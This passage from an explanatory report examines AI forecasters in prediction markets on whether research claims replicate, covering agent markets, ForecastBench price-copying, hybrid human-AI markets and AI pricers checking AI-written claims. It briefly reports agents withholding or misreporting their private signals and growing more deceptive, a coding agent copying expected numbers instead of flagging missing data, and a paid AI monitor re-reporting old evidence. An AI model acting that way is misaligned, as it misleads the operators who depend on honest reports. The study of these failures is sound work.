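| Medium | all three are "yes" (one is "no") | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | almost 1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | all three are "yes" (they are) | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | exactly two are "yes" (all three are) | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 22% | 17% |

The hard markets have the same structure as the nap example. In the very hard ones, each agent saw the other two agents' signals but not its own. Each saw two yeses and so put the contract at 0.50. The last agent could work out the answer, but only by noticing that the agent before it had left the price alone. If the last agent's signal had been "no", the previous agent could have deduced the answer and would have moved the price to 0 or 1. This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's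 hat except their own. The January models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when asked, but Galanis found no sign that they recognised it in the market.

The results for the easier markets probably overstate how much the agents learned from each other. In the medium markets, the agent with the "no" signal knew the answer without looking at the price, and it always traded last, so the April models' perfect score there shows that they could trade sensibly on their own information. In the easy and hard markets, every signal and the correct answer were "yes", so agents that kept buying on good news would have moved the price toward the correct answer. Galanis found that the weaker teams' prices drifted to about 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard markets, although the correct answers were opposite.

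Some prices were also very bad, which the medians don't show. Galanis opened the January markets at prices of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, which had an average squared error of 0.274. The closing prices had an average error of 0.266, so trading barely improved accuracy. With the April models, the error fell much more, from 0.277 to 0.149.

In the very hard markets, the April models mainly made fewer confident mistakes. The share of closing prices within 0.1 of the wrong answer fell from 30% across all January teams to 10%, while the share near 0.50 rose from 38% to 66%. A price of 0.50 is less harmful than a confident error, but agents would also forecast 0.50 if they learned nothing from each other, and a funder could not tell that apart from a real toss-up. The September 2026 version of the study does not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

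People have trouble with this kind of reasoning too. Galanis cites an experiment by Kneeland in which 93% of participants acted rationally, but only 44% also reasoned at least two levels deep about other people's rationality, and 22% at least three. Page and Siemroth found that prices in 664 experimental markets reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of what individual traders knew privately. Galanis had no human traders in the same markets, so the comparison is loose, but AI agents seem to have a similar limit.

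Neither public comments nor longer trading helped. The comments may have failed because the agents were competing. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40, and they often withheld or misreported their signals. In a further 1,728 markets, Galanis gave agents findings from the first wave, such as which trading position earned most. This general advice did not make prices more accurate, and the agents became more deceptive.

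An operator who runs all the agents can avoid this problem by giving their findings to one model. In Galanis's markets, that model would only have to count the yeses. A market makes more sense when the agents belong to developers who would not otherwise share what they know.

### Why a good price discourages research

Agents can also rely on the price too much. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out a paradox, which *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) restates. If research is costly and the price reflects everything researchers find, researchers earn no more than traders who just read the price. Nobody then has a reason to do research, so the price has no findings to reflect. Research is therefore profitable only if prices leave out some of what researchers find.

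Economists usually resolve the paradox by assuming that some people trade for reasons unrelated to an asset's value, which makes the price less informative. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) shows that such traders aren't necessary. Under different assumptions about how traders treat risk, the price still combines their information imperfectly, so research keeps some value.

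The LMSR eases the problem because the sponsor pays whoever brings new evidence first, but it pays nothing for confirming that a price is right. Suppose the price is 0.70, and 10 cents of research would reveal whether the correct probability is 0.70 or 0.40. If the correct probability is 0.40, correcting the price earns about 19 cents per dollar of b. With b at $1.22, which was enough to pay for the original forecast in the earlier example, the research is worthwhile only if the trader sees at least a 43% chance that the price is wrong. With b at $10, a chance of about 5% is enough. So the more reliable a market has been, the larger the subsidy it needs to keep traders checking its prices.

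An agent that copies the price has no reason to trade under an LMSR, so it does no direct harm. The harm comes when an operator counts the agent's forecast as an independent opinion, or pays the agent for accuracy that it got from the price.

### Copying on ForecastBench

Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and for these, entrants in its main contest receive the price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that several models copied this price. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median gap between all its forecasts and the price was half a percentage point.

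In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any of 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, had been more accurate than the market price. Each had forecast at least 50 market questions that had since resolved. Dominus compared each forecaster's squared errors with the market's on the same questions, then resampled the questions 2,000 times to estimate how much the difference could vary by chance. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

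The test used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price the forecasters were shown, although Dominus describes the result as losing to the older price. On questions where both prices are known, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. A forecaster that copied the older price exactly would therefore lose to the newer one and, with enough questions, could be among the 442. Dominus also compares forecasters with the older price, which is fairer but makes no allowance for chance. In that comparison, 204 of the 273 systems on the leaderboard (75%) did no better than copying. A few forecasters may also have reliably beaten the older price without beating the newer one.

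Two forecasts, Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017), came close to beating even the newer price. Dominus argues that these two need no correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been the human benchmark since 2024. But the Forecasting Research Institute had picked Cassi's system because it was leading the same contest, so it may have been picked partly because it was lucky.

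ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Converted to Brier scores, where lower is better, Dominus's figures are about 0.235 for the typical model without the price and 0.102 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 0.085. The models relied heavily on the price, and their adjustments made it less accurate. But they had no research tools, so this is weak evidence about agents that investigate a claim.

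A forecaster can be less accurate than the market price and still have information that the price doesn't reflect. Alur and colleagues found that the AIA Forecaster was less accurate than prices in heavily traded markets, but that combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, looked for the same benefit in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It measured how much better a statistical model predicted outcomes when it had an AI forecast as well as the price.

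The average gain was about 0.001 on the LMSR's logarithmic scale, and it did not grow as models improved. With b = 100, a trader who combined the forecast with the price perfectly would gain about 0.1 points per question. Superforecasters' forecasts were worth about 9 points, but that figure comes from 23 people in one round. Most of the AI forecasts came from models that did little or no research of their own. Outside teams' research systems added slightly more, but that result depended on one good round.

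Prices in replication markets are much easier to beat than the market prices on ForecastBench. About half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so the market had nearly settled them, and Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 0.50. Human traders' prices for the Hong Kong replications scored 0.22, compared with 0.077 for the market prices on ForecastBench (lower is better), so an agent that copies a replication price is copying a poor forecast.

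### Hiding the price at first

An operator can keep the price hidden until the agents have recorded a first forecast. Each agent would receive the paper and the replication plan, do its research and submit a sealed probability by a common deadline. Trading would then open, and the agents could see the price and revise their views. If the deadlines were staggered, a developer with two accounts could see the price through one before submitting a forecast from the other.

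The operator also has to pay for the sealed forecasts, for instance according to their Brier scores. Otherwise an agent could skip the research, submit 0.50 and wait to see the market price.

Hiding the price from agents works only if they can't find a similar price elsewhere. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecasting US interest-rate decisions relied heavily on market-based trackers. This should be a smaller problem for research claims, because few replications are traded on a second market.

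Keeping the price hidden permanently would prevent the agents from learning from each other. In the nap example, all three would submit 0.25, and nobody would discover that the claim was certain to replicate. But even after trading opens, the price alone may not be enough, because a price that doesn't move could mean that an agent checked the claim and agreed with the price, or that it never looked. Publishing the sealed forecasts, with a note of what each agent checked, would help the others tell the difference. It could also settle cases like the questionnaire example, if the agents report their findings honestly.

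### Paying for improvement

An operator can also pay agents for improving the price rather than for accuracy. Suppose the price is 0.60 and the correct probability is 0.70. An agent that copies the price has an expected Brier score of 0.22, and one that does the research and forecasts 0.70 has 0.21, so paying by Brier score would reward them almost equally. Under an LMSR with b = 100, the copier earns nothing and the researcher earns about 2.2 points on average.

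Subtracting the market price's score from each forecaster's score doesn't discourage copying the price if prizes depend on rank. When all forecasters answer the same questions, the subtraction leaves their order unchanged. The Vaticinus preprint illustrates this with ForecastBench's July 2024 round, in which the price beat all 130 versions of the AI models, so an exact copy of it would have won. Ranked by improvement over the price, 14 of the top 15 versions had been given the price, including the winner, a version of GPT-4o. The operator should instead pay for the size of the improvement, so that copying earns nothing.

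The opening price affects which agents get credit. If the nap market opens at the correct base rate of 1/8, each of the three agents doubles the price and earns 69 points. If it opens at 0.50, the first agent loses 69 points for honestly moving it to 0.25, while the other two still gain 69 each. An operator that uses profits to decide which agents to keep could drop the one whose information the others needed. Varying the trading order and judging agents over many claims would reduce this risk.

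Agents can also profit by choosing claims whose prices are obviously wrong. This helps correct prices, but it makes an agent look more knowledgeable than it is. To compare agents fairly, the operator would have to assign them the same claims.

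## Markets where people and AI systems trade together

When all the AI traders miss the same thing, someone else has to correct the price. The Penn State group has tried a hybrid market, in which people trade alongside its agents. Whether this is worth the expense depends on what people know that the agents don't, and on whether the price comes to reflect that knowledge.

### The Penn State experiment

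In April 2023, Chakravorti and colleagues ran hybrid markets on 30 SCORE claims, five each from economics, sociology, psychology, marketing, political science and education. The 97 human traders were PhD students, university faculty and other researchers with PhDs.

The experiment used older, feature-based AI traders rather than language models, so it provides little evidence about how people would fare alongside today's AI forecasters.

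Each field had its own one-day event, with five markets that stayed open for 12 hours. People received the papers two days in advance. They got $40 for taking part and $25 to invest in each market, and they kept the proceeds of one market. The organisers picked that market at random and revealed it only after trading closed. Each agent had $500, enough to last the whole day, so two agents had as much money in a market as forty people. The LMSR set the prices, and no participant could trade more than one contract at a time.

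The organisers also ran a market with only agents for every claim, and a third market with only people for claims in economics, sociology and psychology.

### What the tables show

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets consistently matched or outperformed both of the alternatives. Their own tables don't bear this out.

The agents' closing prices were all 0.61 or higher, so the agents in effect predicted that all 30 claims would replicate. They were right about the 17 that did, but so would anyone who always answered "yes". The hybrid markets were on the right side of 0.5 for 16 of those 17.

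The paper measures accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the price and the outcome. Across the 30 claims, hybrid markets scored 0.454 and agents scored 0.470. But this measure favors exaggerated forecasts, and a forecaster who gave every claim a 100% chance would have scored 0.433, better than both. The Brier score doesn't have that flaw. The hybrids' Brier score was 0.246 and the agents' was 0.249, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

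The table below, calculated from the published prices, covers the 15 claims that had all three kinds of market. Eight of them replicated.

| Measure | People, as published | People, with one price corrected | Hybrid | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.443 | 0.407 | 0.453 | 0.484 |
| Brier score | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.258 | 0.262 |
| Claims on the right side of 0.5 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
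| Failures priced below 0.5 (out of 7) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

People have two columns because one published entry is inconsistent. For a sociology claim labelled x0pA, the human price is 0.23 but the human prediction is "replicated". Perhaps someone entered the price of the "will not replicate" contract by mistake, in which case the correct price would be 0.77, the same as the hybrid price. The claim did replicate, so this correction would cut people's average error in sociology from 0.536 to 0.428, nearly erasing the lead of the hybrids, whose error is 0.424.

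The row on failures matters most to a funder looking for doubtful findings. People trading alone priced four of the seven failed claims below 0.5, while the hybrid markets priced none of them that low. People priced one failed psychology claim at 0.17, agents priced it at 0.71, and the two groups trading together priced it at 0.57. The agents' trades apparently outweighed people's correct doubts. The hybrid markets still ranked the claims about as well as people did, as the AUC shows, so part of their problem was that their prices were too high.

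None of these differences is well established. Across all 30 claims, the gap in absolute error between hybrids and agents was 0.016, with a margin of error of about 0.055. According to the PREreview critique, the paper gives no uncertainty estimates and no main outcome chosen in advance, so a repeat of the experiment could neither confirm nor refute its findings. Another objection in the critique is that beating agents that never predict a failure is weak evidence for any conclusion.

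The six events had 214 participants in total, so many of the 97 people must have joined more than one. Some were presumably trading outside their own field, which makes it harder to credit the results to expertise. At $40 each, the 97 people cost at least $3,880, or about $130 a claim before any winnings, compared with about 60 cents for FutureSearch's AI forecasts.

*A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* describes an earlier pilot with 33 graduate students and 12 claims, in which hybrids also had a small and statistically insignificant advantage (an average error of 0.497 against 0.552). The more useful result is that no agent traded in five of the 12 agent-only markets, but agents traded in four of those five once people joined. This is probably because buying one contract lowers the price of the opposite one, enough to attract agents that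 had not been trading. People can thus produce a price in a market that would otherwise have none, though the agents they attract this way would be betting against them.

### What people know that papers leave out

The best reason to want human traders is that they have unpublished knowledge. A sleep researcher may have heard that two laboratories tried the nap experiment and gave up without reporting it, or may know that the recall test only works with a well-trained assistant. An AI trader can't find this by searching, because nobody has written it down.

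No one knows how much private knowledge is worth in a replication market. In interviews after the pilot markets, all eight traders said they had looked at details such as methods, sample sizes and p-values, which a language model can also read. Six mentioned the journal's reputation. Unpublished results were not among the main themes. Markets also seem bad at extracting the private knowledge that traders do have, since the laboratory markets that Galanis cites absorbed less than half of it.

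This advantage might disappear if laboratories routinely posted their failed attempts, because AI traders would find them before most people did. A better model would not remove it simply by reading more carefully.

### Mistakes that differ

People who know nothing special can still improve a price if they make different mistakes from the AI traders, even if they are less accurate overall. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out the condition. Let g be the existing price, f a second forecast and y the outcome, and suppose an operator moves the price a fraction λ of the way from g to f. The Brier score improves most when

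λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

and the improvement is then

(E[(f − g)(g − y)])² / E[(f − g)²]

where E is the average over all claims. What counts is whether the second forecast tends to be above the price when the price is too low, and below it when the price is too high.

Suppose a psychologist's forecasts are always 0.20 above or below the AI price. The claims she rates higher replicate 5 percentage points more often than the price implies, and those she rates lower replicate 5 points less often. The best use of her forecasts is to move each price a quarter of the way towards them, which improves the Brier score by 0.0025.

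A market may never benefit from a trader whose forecasts a formula could use by giving them a small weight. Suppose the price is 0.50, the true probability is 0.55, and the liquidity parameter b is 100. The trader would gain about 0.5 points on average by moving the price to 0.55. But she believes the probability is 0.70, and if she moves the price there, she loses about 4.5 points on average and leaves the price further from the truth. After enough losses, she will probably quit.

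Tiwari and colleagues tested the reverse, adding language models' forecasts to existing ones from markets, human crowds and statistical models. On 4,974 questions, the best of their four models had a Brier score 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Adding the models still improved those forecasts by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%), and the adjustments were larger where few people had taken part. Similarly, people might keep improving AI prices after AI becomes the better forecaster. But these models were fairly small and couldn't search the web for news, and they may differ from human experts in many other ways.

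Direct tests of combining people with AI have had mixed results. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), as summarised in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), tested groups of two to 16 members. Mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only models, apparently because the models were more accurate and the people more varied. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no such benefit in a forecasting tournament about new ventures. Averaging the best person's forecasts with the best model's gave a rank correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, no better than the model alone, and no other pairing of a person and a model helped either.

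The tournament result is expected when one forecaster is much better than the other and both get equal weight. It doesn't rule out a gain from giving the person a small weight. Neither study involves replications, where human experts are much closer in accuracy to the AI systems than they are on many other questions.

### Whether AI has already changed human forecasts

People and AI systems will make different mistakes only as long as people don't get their forecasts from AI. In two studies of the Metaculus crowd, Spiro looked for signs that people already do.

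The first used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first one after 1 February 2023 to see whether it had moved towards what language models would say. The crowd had moved towards the models, with a correlation of 0.20. But it had also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as expected when news comes in, and so did the models' forecasts. After an adjustment for this, a gap of 10 percentage points between the crowd and the models was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points towards the models. The 95% interval ran from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them.

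Spiro's study is very weak evidence of no effect. By Spiro's own calculation, it had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. The forecasts it examined also came from barely two months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters can have been relying on AI, and it used models from later years to stand in for the advice that people might have received.

The other study compared patterns of bias across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd overestimated the chances of events in much the same areas as the models did (a correlation of 0.87). Afterwards the correlation fell to −0.28, although it would be expected to rise if people had begun copying AI. But the later period had only 60 questions, six of them about health, and a change of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92).

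Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing. If that's right, it weakens the case for human traders, because people would bring the same biases to the market even if they never used a chatbot. The early correlation rests on five data points, though, so it is weak evidence at best.

The effects of AI advice on an individual are clearer. Xu and colleagues describe a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate even when its prompt told it to be overconfident. But *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a crowd may learn nothing new if everyone gets the same advice. Each trader improves, but the disagreements that used to cancel out disappear. Chakravorti and colleagues cite an experiment by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice raised individual accuracy but could still make the crowd worse.

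How people use the advice probably matters too. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot with 77 people in Berkeley, who discussed live Polymarket questions in teams of three and then made their own forecasts. People without AI had a Brier score of 0.147, and the four language models on their own averaged 0.055. Those who had a model to consult fell into three groups:

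| How people used the model | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |

The 42 people with a model scored about 0.136 overall, slightly better than people without one and far worse than the models alone. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, similarly found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

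Ming emphasizes the nine people in the last row, who scored higher than the others on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing things from another person's perspective. But nine is a small sample, and Ming sorted people into the three groups after the event. The market price scored 0.035, so anyone who looked it up could have done as well.

### Judging what a claim means

A researcher may notice that a questionnaire doesn't measure what the paper says it measures, or that the analysis drops half the participants without explanation. An experiment on reproduction, which means rerunning a published analysis on the original data, comes closest to testing this kind of judgment. Reproduction is easier than forecasting a replication, but it requires some of the same skills.

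In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published social science paper, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further checks. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and people in the AI-led teams had to pass everything to ChatGPT without reading the paper, code or data themselves.

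| | People only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams had ChatGPT in addition to everything the human-only teams had, yet they found fewer than half as many major errors, perhaps because they relied on it to do some of the checking. Human reviewers were not a reliable benchmark either, since the average team missed about 85% of the errors that the organisers already knew about.

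The experiment took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the AI-led results are badly out of date. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents 221 reproduction tasks from 54 papers to complete without human help. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right, and every task right for 78% of the papers. The figures for OpenAI's Codex were 62.1% and 35.8%. The agents received code and data that the researchers had already checked, so their results aren't directly comparable with the human teams' results, but people have probably lost whatever advantage they had at getting old code to run.

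Alizadeh and colleagues didn't test whether people have also lost their advantage at finding major errors, so this is unknown. One of their results gives some reason to doubt it. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Claude Code recognised all ten when it had only the study's files. When it also had the published paper, its accuracy on these tasks fell to 63%, because it tended to copy the expected number from the paper. A trader that did this would count a claim as confirmed without having checked it.

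Better models may well fix this. In any case, much of the judgment about what a claim means belongs earlier, when someone decides exactly which replication result would make the contract pay. A few experts can do that for each market without trading.

### Whether people trust the price

Researchers whose work gets a low price may accept that price more readily if other researchers helped set it. Seven of the eight traders the Penn State group interviewed said they did not fully trust AI on its own to judge replicability. But the sample was small, all eight had volunteered for a hybrid market, and most had traded in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared.

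Greater accuracy alone wouldn't settle whether people should trade alongside AI systems. Chen and colleagues consider the objection that capable enough agents will make human participation unnecessary. They reply that people still have their own rights and purposes, and information they may choose to withhold, and that deciding whose interests count takes more than capability. This is a good reason for people to write the rules, hear appeals and decide how to use the prices, but a much weaker reason for them to trade. A sociologist who objected to a price of 0.15 would probably get more from appealing to a named person than from knowing that forty colleagues each had $25 in the market.

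### How AI traders could drive people out

Suppose people do have something to add. AI traders could still make it unprofitable for them to turn up.

An AI forecaster reads the paper, looks up the replication record and corrects the obvious mispricings within minutes of the market opening. The mispricings left for people are smaller and harder to find. If an expert can correct a price by only 5 percentage points instead of 20, the sponsor has to raise the subsidy about sixteenfold to keep an hour of the expert's time worthwhile.

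Unpublished knowledge also loses value, even though the AI traders don't have it. Suppose a trader knows of an unreported failure in another laboratory that halves the odds that the nap claim will replicate. If the price is 0.60, the trader can move it to 0.43 and expect to earn 6.0 points when b is 100. If AI traders have already spotted weaknesses in the paper and moved the price to 0.20, the trader can move it to 0.11 and expect to earn 2.8 points.

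Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, models a related effect in a financial market. Every investor sees the same public record and also has a private clue. How far an investor's position responds to the clue is

β / (γv)

where β is how much the clue changes the expected payoff, v is the uncertainty that remains, and γ is the investor's caution about risk. Better AI extracts more from the public record, so the clue changes the forecast less and β falls. The uncertainty v falls too, which encourages bigger bets, but Shimao proves that under certain conditions the first effect wins when investors adopt the AI. They trade less on what they privately know, and random buying and selling hides more of it.

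In a numerical example, the precision with which the price conveyed private information fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrived, and to 2.07 once investors retrained their algorithms on the new prices. In another calculation, the price was about 13% less informative to an observer who could do the advanced analysis and about 36% more informative to one who couldn't. A funder without its own AI forecasters might therefore find such a market more useful than before, while one that already runs them would learn less from it.

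Shimao also gave two language models the same anonymous financial records and then varied a hypothetical private estimate. The newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, adjusted its forecast about 6% less than GPT-5.2 did, a small difference based on only 50 cases.

The result doesn't carry over directly to a replication market. Under an LMSR, a trader who has enough points and cares only about expected winnings still moves the price as far as the clue justifies, so the price reflects the clue if the trader participates. Everyone participates in Shimao's model because getting the clues takes no effort. In a research market, people have to spend evenings reading papers, so some would drop out as rewards fell. The price would then not include what they knew, and no one could tell from the price that anything was missing.

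Nobody has reported letting language models trade alongside people in a market on research claims, so nobody has observed this there. The first step does have a parallel in finance. Chen and colleagues cite work by Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found that GPT-4 could predict stock returns from company news, but that these returns became less predictable as more investors adopted language models.

### Keeping people in the market

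An operator could reserve part of the money for people, or cap what AI traders may hold. This would have helped in the Penn State markets, where a few agents could outspend a much larger group of researchers. In a market of Kelly bettors, the price is the average of everyone's forecasts, weighted by wealth. If people held half the money and forecast 0.40 while the AI traders forecast 0.70, the price would be 0.55. Giving people this influence can reduce the price's accuracy as much as improve it, depending on whether they are right. A reserved stake also gives them no reason to do research.

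Slower trading, such as clearing orders in batches, might protect people who can't watch the market all day. Chen and colleagues tested this in two versions of a simulation, with simulated traders standing in for people. In the first, which used simple agents, slow traders lost an average of 3.4 without batches and gained 9.2 with them. In the second, which used Claude models instead, slow traders lost an average of 0.83 even with batches.

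A human-only round before the AI traders join gives people first pick of the mispricings and gives the operator a record of what they thought before seeing an AI price. Tiwari and colleagues found that this kind of independence is valuable. When they showed their language models the existing forecast, the most the models could add to it fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072 on the Brier scale. However, the sponsor pays people for facts that an AI forecaster would supply for a few cents. Setting the opening price at the replication rate for the claim's p-value would avoid the most obvious waste. The operator also can't stop people from asking a chatbot at home, and the round becomes less useful as more of them do so.

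The other option is to let the AI traders go first and then pay people to contest the result. The operator would publish each price with the evidence behind it, and anyone who thought a price was wrong could trade against it in a second market with a much larger subsidy. Setting b at $1,215 would be enough to pay for an expert's hour if the price is 20 points off. A sponsor would then have to set aside about $2.5 million to cover all 3,000 of SCORE's claims, or about $42,000 to cover 50 contested ones, and would expect to pay out about $100 for each 20-point correction.

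This is the most promising of the remedies because it puts scarce human hours into claims that people think they know something about. It works only if the contested claims get tested, so they would need priority for replication. Some challenges could be settled sooner. If the complaint is about a coding error, someone can rerun the analysis, which Brodeur and colleagues say costs about $365 per study at leading economics journals.

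Payment for an objection has to depend on how the claim turns out, because paying a fee for every objection would attract too many of them. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, an AI monitor paid per report kept re-reporting old evidence, and the number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per run.

Contested claims are not a fair sample, so they can't show whether people improve prices in general. To find out, the operator would need to run human-only markets on randomly chosen claims and keep the AI forecasts sealed until trading closed. It could then put both sets of forecasts into Tiwari and colleagues' formula. The operator would need about 400 resolved claims to tell people's contribution from luck if their disagreements were worth 5 percentage points, as the psychologist's were in the earlier example, and about 100 if they were worth 10 points.

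## AI systems pricing claims that AI systems wrote

People wrote nearly all the claims in the markets described so far. When an AI research agent writes the claim, the AI forecaster that prices it may repeat the agent's mistakes as well as those of other traders.

Suppose a research agent runs the nap experiment and writes the paper. An AI pricer could overrate the paper's claim for three reasons. It may show self-preference, giving a higher probability to claims in text that resembles its own. It may share a blind spot with the research agent and overlook the same flaw, for instance that the people who stayed awake took the recall test later in the day. Or both systems may have relied on the same wrong source, such as an earlier sleep study with faulty data.

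An operator can deal with self-preference by hiding the claim's author or having another program rewrite the text. Neither step changes when people took the recall test or corrects the earlier study.

### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose a research agent drafts 100 claims, 40 of them flawed. It checks its own work and drops 24 of the flawed claims, leaving 76 claims, 16 of them flawed. (For simplicity, no check rejects a sound claim.) If a pricer's errors are independent of the agent's, it catches 60% of the remaining flaws, the same rate as the agent's own check. About six flawed claims get through, or 10% of those the pricer accepts. If the pricer shares the agent's blind spots, it catches only 10% of the remaining flaws, because most of them are flaws it can't detect either. About 14 flawed claims get through, or 19% of those it accepts.

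An ordinary accuracy test could favour the worse pricer. On the original 100 claims, the independent pricer would catch 24 of the 40 flaws, while the other pricer would catch the 24 that the agent caught, plus one or two more. To see which pricer is better, a tester has to use claims that have already passed the agent's own check.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the example above, the pricer's gain is 11 percentage points if its errors are independent of the agent's and 2 if it shares the agent's blind spots. They found the largest gains when solver and checker came from different model families, and the smallest when a model checked itself. Models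 in two of the newer families already checked their work unprompted in 96% and 73% of their answers, so a second check by the same model may find little more.

Models can still catch some of their own errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that models judged the steps of their own mathematical solutions correctly more often than the steps themselves were correct. A checker that approved every step would have been right only as often as the steps were correct, so these models must have rejected some incorrect steps.

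*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large the effect of shared blind spots can be. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, then judged answers without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a pricer that catches 60% of other systems' flaws would catch 39% to 15% of its own. In the example, 14% to 18% of the accepted claims would then be flawed. These models did worse on medical images than on general ones, so the figures may not carry over to research papers.

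Self-preference can't explain all of this. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, and so had no text of their own to prefer, they made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

### How much is really self-preference

Researchers have often reported that language models favour their own answers, but a judge can also pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the substitute almost as often, authorship explains little of the preference. In the experiments they repeated, the judge's difficulty with the questions accounted for about 90% of the self-preference on average, and only about half of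 the earlier results stayed statistically significant.

Some self-preference remained. In one test of the Qwen2.5 family, it rose from about zero in the three smallest models to 12 percentage points in the 32-billion-parameter model. Self-preference might therefore matter more in today's leading models, which the experiment did not include.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to remove self-preference by changing the text. Five open models judged pairs of answers to reading-comprehension questions. When Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms, the judge became less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. When they had the judge rewrite the competing answer so that both were in the same style, self-preference increased, apparently because the judge now chose the answer it agreed with.

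Rewriting every claim in one neutral style takes little effort and is probably worthwhile. But an AI forecaster that makes the same mistake as the claim's author will still overprice the claim.

### Relying on the same wrong paper

Systems from different companies can rely on the same wrong paper. A system pricing a claim can catch some of these errors by reading the papers that the claim's author cites. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, including citations that misreported the cited work. On astrophysics papers, a reviewing system that always fetched the cited papers caught 47% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. On machine learning papers, fetching the cited papers gave no clear advantage, perhaps because the models' training had covered that literature better.

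Fetching a cited paper shows only whether the author described it correctly. If the cited paper is wrong, the author and the pricer will both accept its conclusion, and nothing in either system's reasoning will look suspicious.

The literature as a whole may mislead models in a similar way. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that a reviewer may have a poor sense of what failure looks like if over 85% of the papers it was trained on report positive results. This hypothesis has not yet been tested. If it is right, adding more model families would not help much, because they would all have learned from the same journals.

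### An experiment with AI-written claims

Takagi's *Can LLM Prediction Markets Separate Novel Research from Noise?* reports the closest experiment to a market in AI-written claims. An autonomous research agent had produced 35 claims, mostly about how to automate research, in three runs in April 2026. Five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 each gave a probability that a claim was right. One copy played a sceptic, one an optimist, one a methodologist and one an expert in the field, and the fifth started from a base rate of 60%. The "price" was the average of their five forecasts, and there was no trading.

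On the 17 claims that Takagi could score, the price had a Brier score of 0.177. The base-rate persona did better on its own, with 0.145, and the sceptic scored 0.289, worse than always answering 50%. Takagi's calibration table covers 18 claims rather than 17 and implies that 13 counted as true, so always forecasting 72% would have scored about 0.20. The price beat that by about 0.02, on very few claims.

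The scoring was also circular. Some claims had a status such as "verified" or "killed", but Takagi scored those still active by the research agent's own confidence, counting a claim as true if that confidence was at least 0.7 and false if it was below 0.5. For these claims, the forecasters were partly predicting the agent's confidence, so a forecaster that shared the agent's blind spots would have scored better than one that found a real flaw the agent had missed.

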